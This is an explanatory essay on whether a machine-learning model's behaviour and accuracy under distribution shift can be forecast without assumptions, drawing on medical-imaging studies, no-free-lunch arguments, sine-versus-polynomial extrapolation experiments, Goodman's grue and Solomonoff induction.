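# Whether out-of-distribution behaviour can be predicted without assumptions about the shift

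## What is being predicted, and what a distribution shift is

Developers train a machine-learning model on one collection of examples and usually test it on other examples from the same collection. The model is then applied to cases from elsewhere, such as other hospitals or later years. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of cases used to train or test a model and the distribution of cases it is later applied to. Such shifts are common, and they raise the question of how far a model's behaviour on the later cases can be predicted, and what assumptions that requires.

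For example, in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The network takes a small square from a microscope image of stained tissue and decides whether the middle of the square contains tumour. It was trained on 302,436 squares from three hospitals and was right on 96.6% of other squares from the same hospitals. At two hospitals that were not in the training data, it was right on 78.7% and 67.3% of squares, and nobody could have predicted the 67.3% from the 96.6%. Guessing would score 50% at the hospital with the lower accuracy, because half the squares there contain tumour, according to the dataset description in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021).

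Forecasting a fall every time would also be wrong. The tumour images come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets chosen partly because performance dropped on them. The paper also describes datasets where a shift did no appreciable harm. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested networks that read chest X-rays, both at the hospitals that supplied their training data and at outside hospitals. Results were significantly worse at the outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The other two showed no significant difference, but both relied on an outside hospital system with only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a modest drop.

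### Support and the kinds of shift

Write x for an input (the image) and y for its correct label (tumour or no tumour). A distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each pair. Call the training distribution P_tr and the later one P_te. A shift has occurred when

$$P_{tr}(x, y) \neq P_{te}(x, y),$$

which is the definition that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use. Cases drawn from P_tr are in-distribution (ID), and cases drawn from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Often the data come from several environments, meaning settings such as hospitals that each have their own distribution over the same variables. The training distribution is then a weighted mixture of environments. A shift can change the weights, so that a hospital which supplied a tenth of the training images supplies half of the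 later ones, or it can bring in a hospital whose weight in training was zero.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Some shifts stay inside the support of the training distribution and only change how often its inputs appear, while others introduce inputs from outside it. The simulations in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* include one of each kind. In one, the source images were of adequate, good or excellent quality and the later images were all adequate. In the other, the later images were of insufficient quality, a class that did not occur in the source distribution.

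Researchers further classify shifts by what stays fixed. Any joint distribution of x and y can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y). The two best-studied kinds of shift each change one factor in one of these products and leave the other factor fixed.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the probability of each label given the input stays the same:

$$P_{te}(x) \neq P_{tr}(x), \qquad P_{te}(y|x) = P_{tr}(y|x).$$

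A new hospital might see older patients, for instance, while the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a predictor learned in one place is then equally valid in the other, provided the training data cover the support of the new distribution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The relation between image and label is unchanged, since a cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data include no examples of what cartoon cats look like.

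Under label shift, the labels change in frequency while the distribution of inputs given each label stays the same:

$$P_{te}(y) \neq P_{tr}(y), \qquad P_{te}(x|y) = P_{tr}(x|y).$$

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* gives counts from three sources. In the test data from Duke, where the model originated, 36 of 78 breast masses were malignant. At Emory it was 27 of 103, and in a third dataset 447 of 449. Suppose that a certain image at Duke has an even chance of showing a malignant mass. If malignant and benign masses look the same everywhere, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the base rates, (27/76) ÷ (36/42), or about 0.41. The same image at Emory then has a 29% chance of being malignant. In the third dataset it has a 99.6% chance. (The patients at these sites also differed in age, so pure label shift is a simplification.)

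The relation between input and label can also change in its own right:

$$P_{te}(y|x) \neq P_{tr}(y|x).$$

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), or how labels depend on inputs. The pneumonia study contains a likely case. The labelling method for Mount Sinai Hospital in New York counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was more liberal than the labelling elsewhere, so identical images could get different labels at different hospitals. Label shift also alters P(y|x), as the Duke and Emory figures show, but there the new value follows from the new base rate. With concept shift, the old data don't determine the new relation. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs.

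Real shifts between hospitals rarely fit one formula. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate-cancer model that is trained on images of younger patients from a high-resolution scanner and then used in clinics with older patients and weaker scanners, so both the anatomy and the imaging change. For the lymph-node network, a change in label frequency does not explain the drop in accuracy, because tumour squares made up half the training data and half the data at the hospital where accuracy was 67.3%. Differences in how laboratories stain tissue are a more likely cause.

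### Four forecasts under one name

"Predicting out-of-distribution behaviour" can mean at least four tasks:

- (a) What will this fixed network output on this particular input?
- (b) How often will it show some behaviour over future inputs that nobody has listed?
- (c) Will its outputs be correct?
- (d) How will a network behave that nobody has trained, or fine-tuned (trained further on new data), yet?

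Task (a) needs no assumption about the shift, because one can run the network on any input, however strange, and see the output. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but the network's weights are fixed, so the same input gives the same output if the random seed and the rest of the computation are fixed too. Somebody might want to know the output without running the network, perhaps because the output would trigger a dangerous action. They would then need a theory of how the network works, which they could still check by running the network in a safe setting.

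In task (b) we know the weights but not the inputs. A hospital manager may want to know what share of next year's slides the tumour network will flag. If the manager has 1,000 slides drawn at random from next year's distribution, they can run the network on all of them and count how many it flags. This estimate needs no labels and will be within about three percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. But next year's slides do not exist yet, and this year's are a fair sample of them only if nothing relevant changes. The problem is worse for rare behaviours. If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 random trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and even that bound is no longer guaranteed once the distribution of inputs changes.

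Correctness, task (c), depends on something outside the network. An evaluator could have every image from the new hospital and every output of the network, and still not know how many outputs were right. Yu and colleagues sort evaluation methods by the data available to the evaluator. If the evaluator has labelled cases from the new distribution, they can measure performance directly. If they have inputs but no labels, they have to predict it, for example from the network's confidence. If they have neither, they have to look for properties of the model or its training data that are expected to accompany good performance on other distributions.

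For task (d) even the weights are unavailable, and they can affect the outcome a great deal. Vadlamani and colleagues cite an earlier baseline on the lymph-node data with an average accuracy of 70.3% at the unseen test hospital and a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points between training seeds. The seed sets only the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights, so networks trained with the same code on the same images differed widely in accuracy at the new hospital. Someone who knew the data and the training code completely would still have had to allow for a wide range of outcomes.

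Prediction requires assumptions when the inputs, the labels or the weights are unknown, and a person forecasting the accuracy of next year's model at next year's hospitals knows none of them. A good answer to one prediction task can also be useless for another. For example, a forecast can be exactly right about how often the network will report a tumour, even if most of those reports are wrong.

### Two meanings of "causal feature"

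The phrase "causal features" has two meanings when applied to a model. A cause of the label is a feature of the world that helps to produce the correct answer, such as a lung infection when the label is "pneumonia". A cause of the output is a feature inside the network that changes the output when it is altered, and it may have nothing to do with the disease.

A pneumonia detector can score well on chest X-rays from two hospital systems by recognising the system instead of the disease. Technicians place a small metal token at the edge of each image to mark left and right, and the tokens varied between hospital systems. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system from the image alone. It was right on 99.95% of test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai, and the token was one of the cues it used. Knowing the hospital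 system helps a great deal in predicting the pneumonia label, since 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had that label and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. A rule that predicted pneumonia from the hospital system alone had an AUC of 0.861.

Castro and colleagues test whether an image causes its label by asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had edited the image first. Erasing the token from the image would not change the result of a laboratory test for pneumonia, so the token does not cause the label. But if a network has an internal feature that detects the token and raises the pneumonia score, switching that feature off lowers the score, so the feature is a cause of the network's output.

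Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital in this way by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and varying only where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of patients in each system had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana, the outside system. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those two systems and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used hospital identity when it helped predict pneumonia, but it doesn't show that they relied on the metal token in particular. In a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so erasing the token would probably have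 changed little.

A network may also encode a feature without using it for the task at hand. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large general-purpose networks for tissue images. The medical centre was easier to predict than the type of cancer from the networks' representations, which are the internal activations that encode an image. This shows that the representations contain information about the centre, but not that classifiers built on them use it. The classifiers' errors are stronger evidence of use, because de Jong and colleagues traced them to images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises later work on 20 such models, which found none that was fully robust to differences between centres.

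### What the data can settle

A quantity is identifiable if the available data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely (or up to a stated ambiguity). Two lines are enough to show how this can fail:

$$y = a\,x_1 + b\,x_2$$

$$x_1 = x_2 \text{ in every training case}$$

Let x₁ stand for tumour tissue and x₂ for a scanner mark that has so far appeared on all the tumour images and no others. The data fix the sum a + b, say at 1, but not a and b separately. The hypotheses a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 are observationally equivalent, meaning that the available data cannot distinguish them, and more images of the same sort would not help. On a tumour image without the mark, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Assuming that b = 0 would settle which is right, since a must then be 1. Assuming instead that tumour and mark will always occur together in future would fix every prediction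 but leave a and b unknown.

The kind of shift can also be unidentifiable. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays have a certain shadow, and 80% of the patients with the shadow are ill, as are 20% of those without it. A new hospital sends unlabelled X-rays, and 68% have the shadow. Under covariate shift, the illness rates with and without the shadow stay the same, so about 61% of the new patients are ill. Under label shift, the shadow rates among ill and healthy patients stay the same (80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy), so 80% of the new patients are ill. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled X-rays equally well. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) says more generally that, in its setting, the two kinds of shift cannot be distinguished from data alone. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) considers a broader family that contains both,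 and finds it "not fully identifiable" without labels from the new distribution or further assumptions.

### The strong claim

Hardly anyone disputes that forecasts of correctness under shift need some assumption. Castro and colleagues write that if nothing can be assumed about how the new data differ, performance on them can be arbitrarily poor, and a no-free-lunch theorem formalizes this idea. The strong claim, which goes much further, is that any forecast under shift must assume which features are causal.

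The best argument for it is an example from Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. It is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise:

$$X_1 = \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + \text{noise}$$

Each noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to predict Y, and X₁ is a cause of Y while X₂ is an effect of it. The number β depends on the environment. It is 10 in one training environment and 20 in another, and in both X₂ predicts Y better than X₁ does. With β = 10, the best linear rule that uses X₂ alone multiplies it by about 0.1. In a new environment where β is −200, a case with Y = 1 has an X₂ of around −200, so this rule returns roughly −20. The rule that predicts Y from X₁ has the same average error in every environment. If β can take any value,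 a linear rule's worst-case error stays finite only if the rule uses X₁ alone. A forecaster who does not know which variable is the cause seems unable to tell which rule to trust.

Arjovsky does not make the strong claim. He says that out-of-distribution generalisation is unsolvable without assumptions, but he treats causality as a tool and holds that different tasks call for different assumptions. The claim also needs to be more precise before anyone can test it. It does not hold for task (a), since running a network requires no assumptions about causes. For the other tasks, "causal" could refer to causes of the label or causes of the output, and a forecaster might know one but not the other. A counterexample would be a forecast of type (b), (c) or (d) that holds under a real shift and rests on a stated assumption that involves no causes of either kind.

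## Two curves that fit the same data

The scanner-mark example depended on two features that had always occurred together, but the same problem arises with a single input, because many different curves can fit any finite set of observations. Two theorems make this precise. The better-known one has little bearing on real data, while a newer one is closer to the problem of distribution shift.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

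The target is the function that gives every input its correct label. In 1996, David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that if all possible targets are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same average error on inputs outside its training data.

Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with the label 0 or 1, and a learner has seen five of them. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the other three, and all eight fit the data perfectly. Each unseen input has the label 0 in four of these labellings and 1 in the other four, so any prediction for it is correct in exactly half of them. This is true however the learner arrived at its prediction, so even a large neural network does no better than random guessing when averaged over the eight labellings.

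In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count the functions that fit the data in the general case. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs seen, there are k^(n−m) such functions. For any unseen input and any label, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them assign that label to that input.

The proof averages uniformly over all targets, which amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decided each label. The five known labels then carry no information about the other three. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, point out that even interpolation is impossible under this assumption, and that no real machine-learning problem satisfies it. If tumour labels were coin tosses, the lymph-node network would almost certainly not have achieved high accuracy on new squares from its training hospitals.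 The theorem does show that learning needs some assumption, but a mild one may be enough, for instance that similar images tend to have the same label.

The theorem is also not specific to distribution shift, since the unseen inputs may come from the same distribution as the seen ones. In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) give a more realistic version that allows for unevenly distributed data, and it is not specific to shift either. They find that the amount of data a learner needs grows with the exponential of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

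### A sine and a polynomial

A stronger argument about extrapolation needs only two targets, and both can be well behaved. Aguilar and colleagues use the sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

$$\sin x \;\approx\; x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Suppose all the training data lie between −π and π. The curves are hard to tell apart there, and even at x = π they differ by only 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π. The root-mean-square gap between the curves is 0.0016 from −π to π and about 230 from π to 3π. Both curves are smooth and have short formulas, so the assumptions that make the no-free-lunch theorem inapplicable don't help to choose between them.

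Aguilar and colleagues call two curves ε-observationally equivalent on a window if their root-mean-square gap over the training inputs is at most ε. Suppose a learner has n samples from the window, each equal to the true curve plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A test is any procedure that looks at these samples and names one of the two curves. Comparing training errors is a test in this sense, and so is cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. Their Proposition 1 says that for every test

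$$\min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \Pr[\text{the test names } P_k \text{ when } P_k \text{ is true}] \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Guessing corresponds to Φ(0) = 0.5.

The proof starts from the fact that a test's success rate in the worse of the two cases cannot exceed its average over both. For a given set of inputs, the test with the best average chooses whichever curve lies closer to the data. It succeeds with probability Φ(S/2σ), where S² is the sum of the squared gaps between the curves at the sampled inputs. On average, S² is at most nε². Because Φ(√v/2σ) is a concave function of v, the success rate averaged over random inputs cannot exceed the bound.

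If ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and n = 100, then √n·ε/2σ is 0.5. Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so no procedure can be guaranteed to pick the right curve more than about 69% of the time. With n = 10,000, the same quantity is 5 and the bound is nearly 1. If the gap is 0.01 at every input, the best test reaches the bound, so with a hundred times more data it almost always picks the right curve of the two.

More data doesn't settle the choice among all curves, though. One rival is the sine plus 0.001·T₁₀(x/π), where T₁₀ is the tenth Chebyshev polynomial. T₁₀ stays between −1 and 1 whenever its argument does, so this curve stays within 0.001 of the sine inside the window, but at 2π it is 262 away. With ε = 0.001 and 10,000 samples, the bound is back at 0.69. A rival whose gap is σ/√n gives the same bound for any n. More data therefore rules out the original rivals but leaves closer ones, which can still take any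 value outside the window.

Data from slightly outside the window are much more useful. Aguilar and colleagues had a procedure choose 300 times among four sets of input features for fitting a sine. Cross-validation inside the window chose the right set 81.3% of the time and chose polynomials of degree 7 or 9 the other 56 times. Scoring the candidates on a strip just beyond the window chose the right set every time. But the right set was among the four candidates, which a forecaster can't usually count on. The strip also only widens the window, and some curves that agree across the wider window separate further out.

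### What trained models did with the two curves

Aguilar and colleagues tested which continuation a trained model produces by training a network with five hidden layers on values of the sine function between −π and π, then evaluating it between π and 3π. They divided the mean absolute error by the mean absolute value of the true curve, so always predicting zero would give an error of 100%. With x as its input, the network had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it.

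They then trained an identical network on sin x and cos x in place of x. With these Fourier features, the error was 0.3% inside and 0.3% outside. The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and every x beyond π lands on the same point as some x inside the window. In terms of the features, then, the new inputs are inside the support of the training distribution after all. (The feat is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the two features is the answer.)

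If the polynomial is the true curve, the same predictions have an error of 99.8%. The wave stays between −1 and 1 while the polynomial rises to nearly 800, so it is hardly better than predicting zero everywhere.

The experiment also included TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on other time series, and SINDy, which searches for a formula with few terms, here built from powers of x.

| Method and input | Source of the training data | Error if the sine is true | Error if the polynomial is true |
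|---|---|---|---|
| Network, x | sine | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Network, x | polynomial | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| Network, sin x and cos x | sine | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM, x | sine | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM, x | polynomial | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| SINDy, x | polynomial | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

TimesFM continued the data as a wave even when they came from the polynomial. SINDy continued the polynomial data as a polynomial. This was correct, but it would have been badly wrong if the data had come from a sine. Both methods have an inductive bias, which works when it matches the function that generated the data.

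The network that received x matched neither curve, and its errors were almost the same whichever curve had supplied the data. Its units apply tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, so its output must eventually level off. Anyone who knows the architecture can predict this without knowing which curve is true. Proposition 1 does not limit this prediction, because it is about what the network will output (task (a) from the previous section), while the proposition is about which curve is correct.

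The proposition also does not explain the network's failure. The data contained no noise, so a perfect test could have distinguished the two curves, which makes the bound vacuous. The experiment does show that training error does not predict failure outside the window. The two networks had the same error inside the window, but outside it one network's error was about 520 times the other's.

A slightly wrong assumption can even fit the data better than the right one. In a further test, the target was periodic in several inputs, and the researchers gave a network features whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error inside the window was 0.004, compared with 0.008 for a network with the correct features. Outside the window, its error was 0.258, compared with 0.008. Anyone who chose between the two by their fit to the data would have chosen the wrong one. In another version of the test, a network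 with correct features for only some of the inputs had a larger error outside the window than one with no special features.

### Assumptions about shape and assumptions about causes

The sine example has only one input, so there is no need to ask which feature is causal. The extrapolation can still go wrong unless we assume something about the curve's shape, namely that it repeats every 2π. This is evidence against the strong claim that every forecast under shift must assume which features are causal, but it is weak evidence because the researchers made the data themselves and knew which features to supply.

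Aguilar and colleagues also fitted models to predict the orbital periods of planets. Kepler's third law says that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from its star, divided by the star's mass. They fitted the models to 1,881 known planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets further out. A network that received distance and mass had an error of 79.0% on the outer planets, while linear regression on the logarithms of the same two quantities had an error of 3.8%. Both methods had the same causal information, but only the regression, which had the right functional form, could extrapolate. The test is easier than it looks, however, because astronomers often use Kepler's law to calculate a planet's distance from its period.

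The same researchers trained a network on lymph-node images from three of the hospitals. Its AUC was about 0.998 on other images from those hospitals and 0.754 at a hospital it had not seen. When they first converted every image to one standard set of stain colours, the AUC at the unseen hospital rose to 0.984. A random recolouring of the same mathematical form instead lowered it from 0.754 to 0.631. The improvement depended on an assumption that is at least partly causal, namely that the colours differ because laboratories stain tissue differently, and that this difference has nothing to do with whether the tissue contains a tumour.

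### Guarantees relative to a model

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) respond to the no-free-lunch theorem by arguing that it presupposes a "data-only" picture of learning, in which an algorithm takes in only data. Many standard algorithms also require a model, meaning a class of candidate rules that the user chooses. If the class is not too flexible, one can prove that, given enough data, such an algorithm will very probably find a rule whose error is close to the lowest in the class. The algorithm is therefore justified relative to the model, although Sterkenburg adds in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that no model has an absolute justification.

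This is a good answer to the claim that the theorem makes all learning algorithms equally unjustified, but it helps less with the two curves. Least-squares regression over the class of curves a·sin x + b·cos x can recover a sine exactly from two noise-free points. Over the polynomials up to degree 9, it finds a curve that fits the window almost perfectly. Both results are close to the best in their class on the window, but the polynomial is wrong by hundreds at 3π. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the training distribution, which is false under a shift. The extrapolation therefore depends on the assumption made in choosing the class.

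### Simplicity

Perhaps one general assumption could replace all the specific ones. In 2024 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real datasets share a low-complexity structure, that neural networks are biased towards such structure, and that this match explains why a single type of model can do well on many problems. They define complexity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, developed the idea in 2025. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, likewise find that networks are biased towards functions that are simple in this sense.

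*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular networks could fit even these random labels almost perfectly, yet they do well on new images when trained on the real labels. Something must steer them towards good rules among the many that fit the training data, and a preference for simple rules in a world with simple patterns is a plausible explanation.

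As a guide to extrapolation it is much weaker. Aguilar and colleagues also compared the curves x² and 4^(x−1), which both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2 and stay fairly close in between. At x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. It is hard to say which is simpler. When the data came from x², a fit that assumed a power law had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. When they came from the exponential, the same fit had an error of 99.8%. (The fit inside the window did favour the right family in both cases, so here the data could help. A preference for simplicity could not.)

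Ebtekar and colleagues have a more basic objection. If the reason to expect simple patterns is that simple patterns have worked before, that argument also extrapolates, from past problems to the next one. The counting proof applies again if we treat each whole problem as a single input and its correct solution as the label. However many problems a learner has solved, every possible solution to the next one occurs in equally many of the sequences that fit its experience. Appealing to evolution does not avoid this problem. In their toy example, creatures survive if their genes give the right answer to each day's test. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

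### Grue

"Simple" is also hard to define. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the simplicity of an individual rule depends on the language used to describe it. A description that is short in one language can be long in another, and the data don't determine which language to use. Counting parameters doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a family of curves with a single parameter can be extremely flexible. The family sin(αx), whose only parameter is α, can separate arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points in every possible way. Sterkenburg and colleagues contrast this dependence on language with classical learning theory, whose theorems concern the flexibility of a whole class of rules and don't depend on how the rules are written down. They know of no comparable theorem that links the simplicity of individual rules to good predictions.

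The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if people first examine it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for an emerald first examined after that date.

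Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, with a date hidden in it, only because our language treats "green" and "blue" as basic. He added the word "bleen" for things that are first examined before the date and are blue, or are first examined later and are green. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" means "grue if first examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so "green" is the word with a date hidden in it. A rule to prefer the simpler hypothesis therefore gives opposite predictions in the two languages. Whether the sine is simpler than the polynomial also depends on the language, because the sine is a single symbol in a language that has a word for it but an infinite series in one that has only addition and multiplication.

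### Universal induction

The most ambitious attempt to do without a specific assumption is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every possible computer program as a potential source of the data, gives each extra bit of program length half the weight, and predicts by averaging over the programs according to weight and fit. No computer can carry this out exactly, but it has a remarkable property. Measure a predictor's loss at each step by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what then happened. If a mixture gives some predictor the weight w, then

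$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of the predictor} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w},$$

because the mixture always gives the whole sequence at least w times the probability that the predictor gives it. A predictor with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can therefore beat the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, however long the sequence is. This holds for any data whatsoever, even if an adversary chooses them, so it needs no assumption about the shift.

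The language problem also arises in the choice of computer, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes a "gruesome" machine on which a row of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a row of zeros alone. After a run of zeros, predictions based on an ordinary machine favour another zero, while those based on a gruesome machine may favour a switch to ones. Defenders reply that the differences disappear as data accumulate. But a forecast under shift concerns the next stretch of data, before the differences have disappeared. Sterkenburg also warns in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that the known similarity between the probabilities from two machines is a long way from agreement between their predictions.

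Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language but still defend universal induction. They give the machine all the information its user already has, including every programming language and dataset within reach, and measure program length relative to that information. "Green" is then simpler than "grue" for us because of the words and tools we have. They prove that, apart from a constant that depends on the machine, another predictor can outperform this one only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the user lacked. Since no short program can create such information, nobody in the user's position could expect to find a much better method.

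This is a serious answer to the question of which method to use, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the method's predictions will be right. The guarantee also concerns the total loss of a learner that sees each outcome before it predicts the next. Suppose a mixture gives nine-tenths of its weight to the sine and one-tenth to the polynomial, and the polynomial is true. The first clear observation beyond the window corrects the mistake, which adds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to the total loss. But somebody who had to act on the forecast for 3π before seeing any point beyond π would most likely have prepared for a value near 0, when the true value was near 796.

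## Estimating a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data

A hospital that installs a network trained elsewhere can run it on all of its own images in a day, but finding out which answers are correct may take months of follow-up. The hospital has the new inputs and lacks only their labels, whereas in the sine example nothing from beyond the window was available. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that nobody can work out a network's accuracy in this situation without further assumptions, even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution, labels included, and of the new inputs.

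### Identical scans, different accuracies

The same unlabelled images can be consistent with two different accuracies, just as they were consistent with two different illness rates in the earlier example of a shadow on X-rays. Suppose half the patients at the old hospital are ill (y = 1), and the shadow (x = 1) appears on the scans of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier predicts "ill" whenever it finds the shadow, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%. At the new hospital, 84% of scans show the shadow, up from 60% at the old one, and nobody has labelled them.

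Suppose first that this is covariate shift, so that the illness rates with and without the shadow stay the same. At the old hospital 75% of patients with the shadow were ill, and 87.5% of those without it were healthy. The classifier's accuracy at the new hospital is then

$$0.84 \times 0.75 + 0.16 \times 0.875 = 0.77.$$

Now suppose it is label shift, so that the shadow is still on 90% of ill patients' scans and 30% of healthy patients' scans. If π is the share of patients who are ill, then 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.84, which gives π = 0.9. The accuracy is then

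$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.88.$$

So accuracy has either fallen by three points or risen by eight, depending on which assumption holds, and the unlabelled scans are the same in both cases. If neither assumption holds, any accuracy is possible. The classifier would always be right if the shadow now appeared on the scans of all the ill patients and no others, and always wrong if it appeared on the scans of all the healthy patients and no others.

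Both calculations are examples of importance reweighting, which counts each kind of old case more or less heavily to match the new site. Under covariate shift the weight is P_te(x)/P_tr(x), and under label shift it is P_te(y)/P_tr(y). The two assumptions give opposite weights to the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Share of old cases | Weight under covariate shift | Weight under label shift |
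|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, but healthy | 15% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| No shadow, but ill | 5% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Total error at the new hospital | | 23% | 12% |

Garg and colleagues show that, if the classifier could be any rule at all, its accuracy at the new site is identifiable exactly when P_te(y|x) is. To see why with two possible labels, suppose two different versions of P_te(y|x) both fit everything we know. A classifier could answer 1 wherever the first version gives label 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 0 everywhere else. It would be more accurate under the first version wherever the two differ, so we cannot know its accuracy without knowing which version is true.

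Estimating the accuracy of one particular classifier requires a weaker assumption. In the shadow example, many pairs of illness rates (with and without the shadow) give the same overall accuracy, so we could know the accuracy without knowing the rates. We can therefore replace a full assumption about the labels with one about how the classifier's errors behave, as most practical methods do.

Knowing the causes can help a forecaster choose between covariate shift and label shift. If the illness produces the shadow and the new hospital differs only in having more ill patients, label shift is the natural assumption. A forecaster could also have other grounds for assuming it, such as a record of how earlier hospitals differed.

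Unlabelled data generally cannot reveal the type of shift between an old site and a new one, but *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a method for training a classifier that needs no assumption about it. The method instead requires two unlabelled datasets from the new site with different proportions of positive cases, and it assumes that positive cases look the same in both datasets, as do negative cases.

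The same problem arises if a system gives each image a set of candidate labels instead of a single label, with a guarantee that, for images of every class, the set usually includes the right label. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) contains an impossibility proof for this case as well. To meet this guarantee under one possibility that fits the data, the sets have to include labels that are unnecessary under another.

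### Assuming only that the shift is small

Yu and colleagues write that assumptions about both the type and the degree of shift are necessary. One classical kind of forecast makes do with the degree. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

$$d(D, D') = \max_A \, |P_D(A) - P_{D'}(A)|.$$

If the distributions are over pairs of input and label, then "the classifier is wrong" is one of these events, so its probability can change by at most d. If a classifier has an error of 2% at the old site, and the distance between the two sites' distributions is 0.05, its error at the new site will be at most 7%.

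This bound is a forecast of accuracy under shift that assumes only the size of the shift, so it refutes the strong claim that every such forecast must assume which features are causal. It is less useful in practice, because the forecaster has to know d, the distance between the joint distributions, and unlabelled inputs only give a minimum for d. In the shadow example, the distance between the input distributions is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24, so d is at least 0.24. It is exactly 0.24 under covariate shift, 0.40 under label shift, and 0.80 if the shadow now appears only on the scans of healthy patients. In that last case accuracy falls from 80% to zero, which is the most the bound allows.

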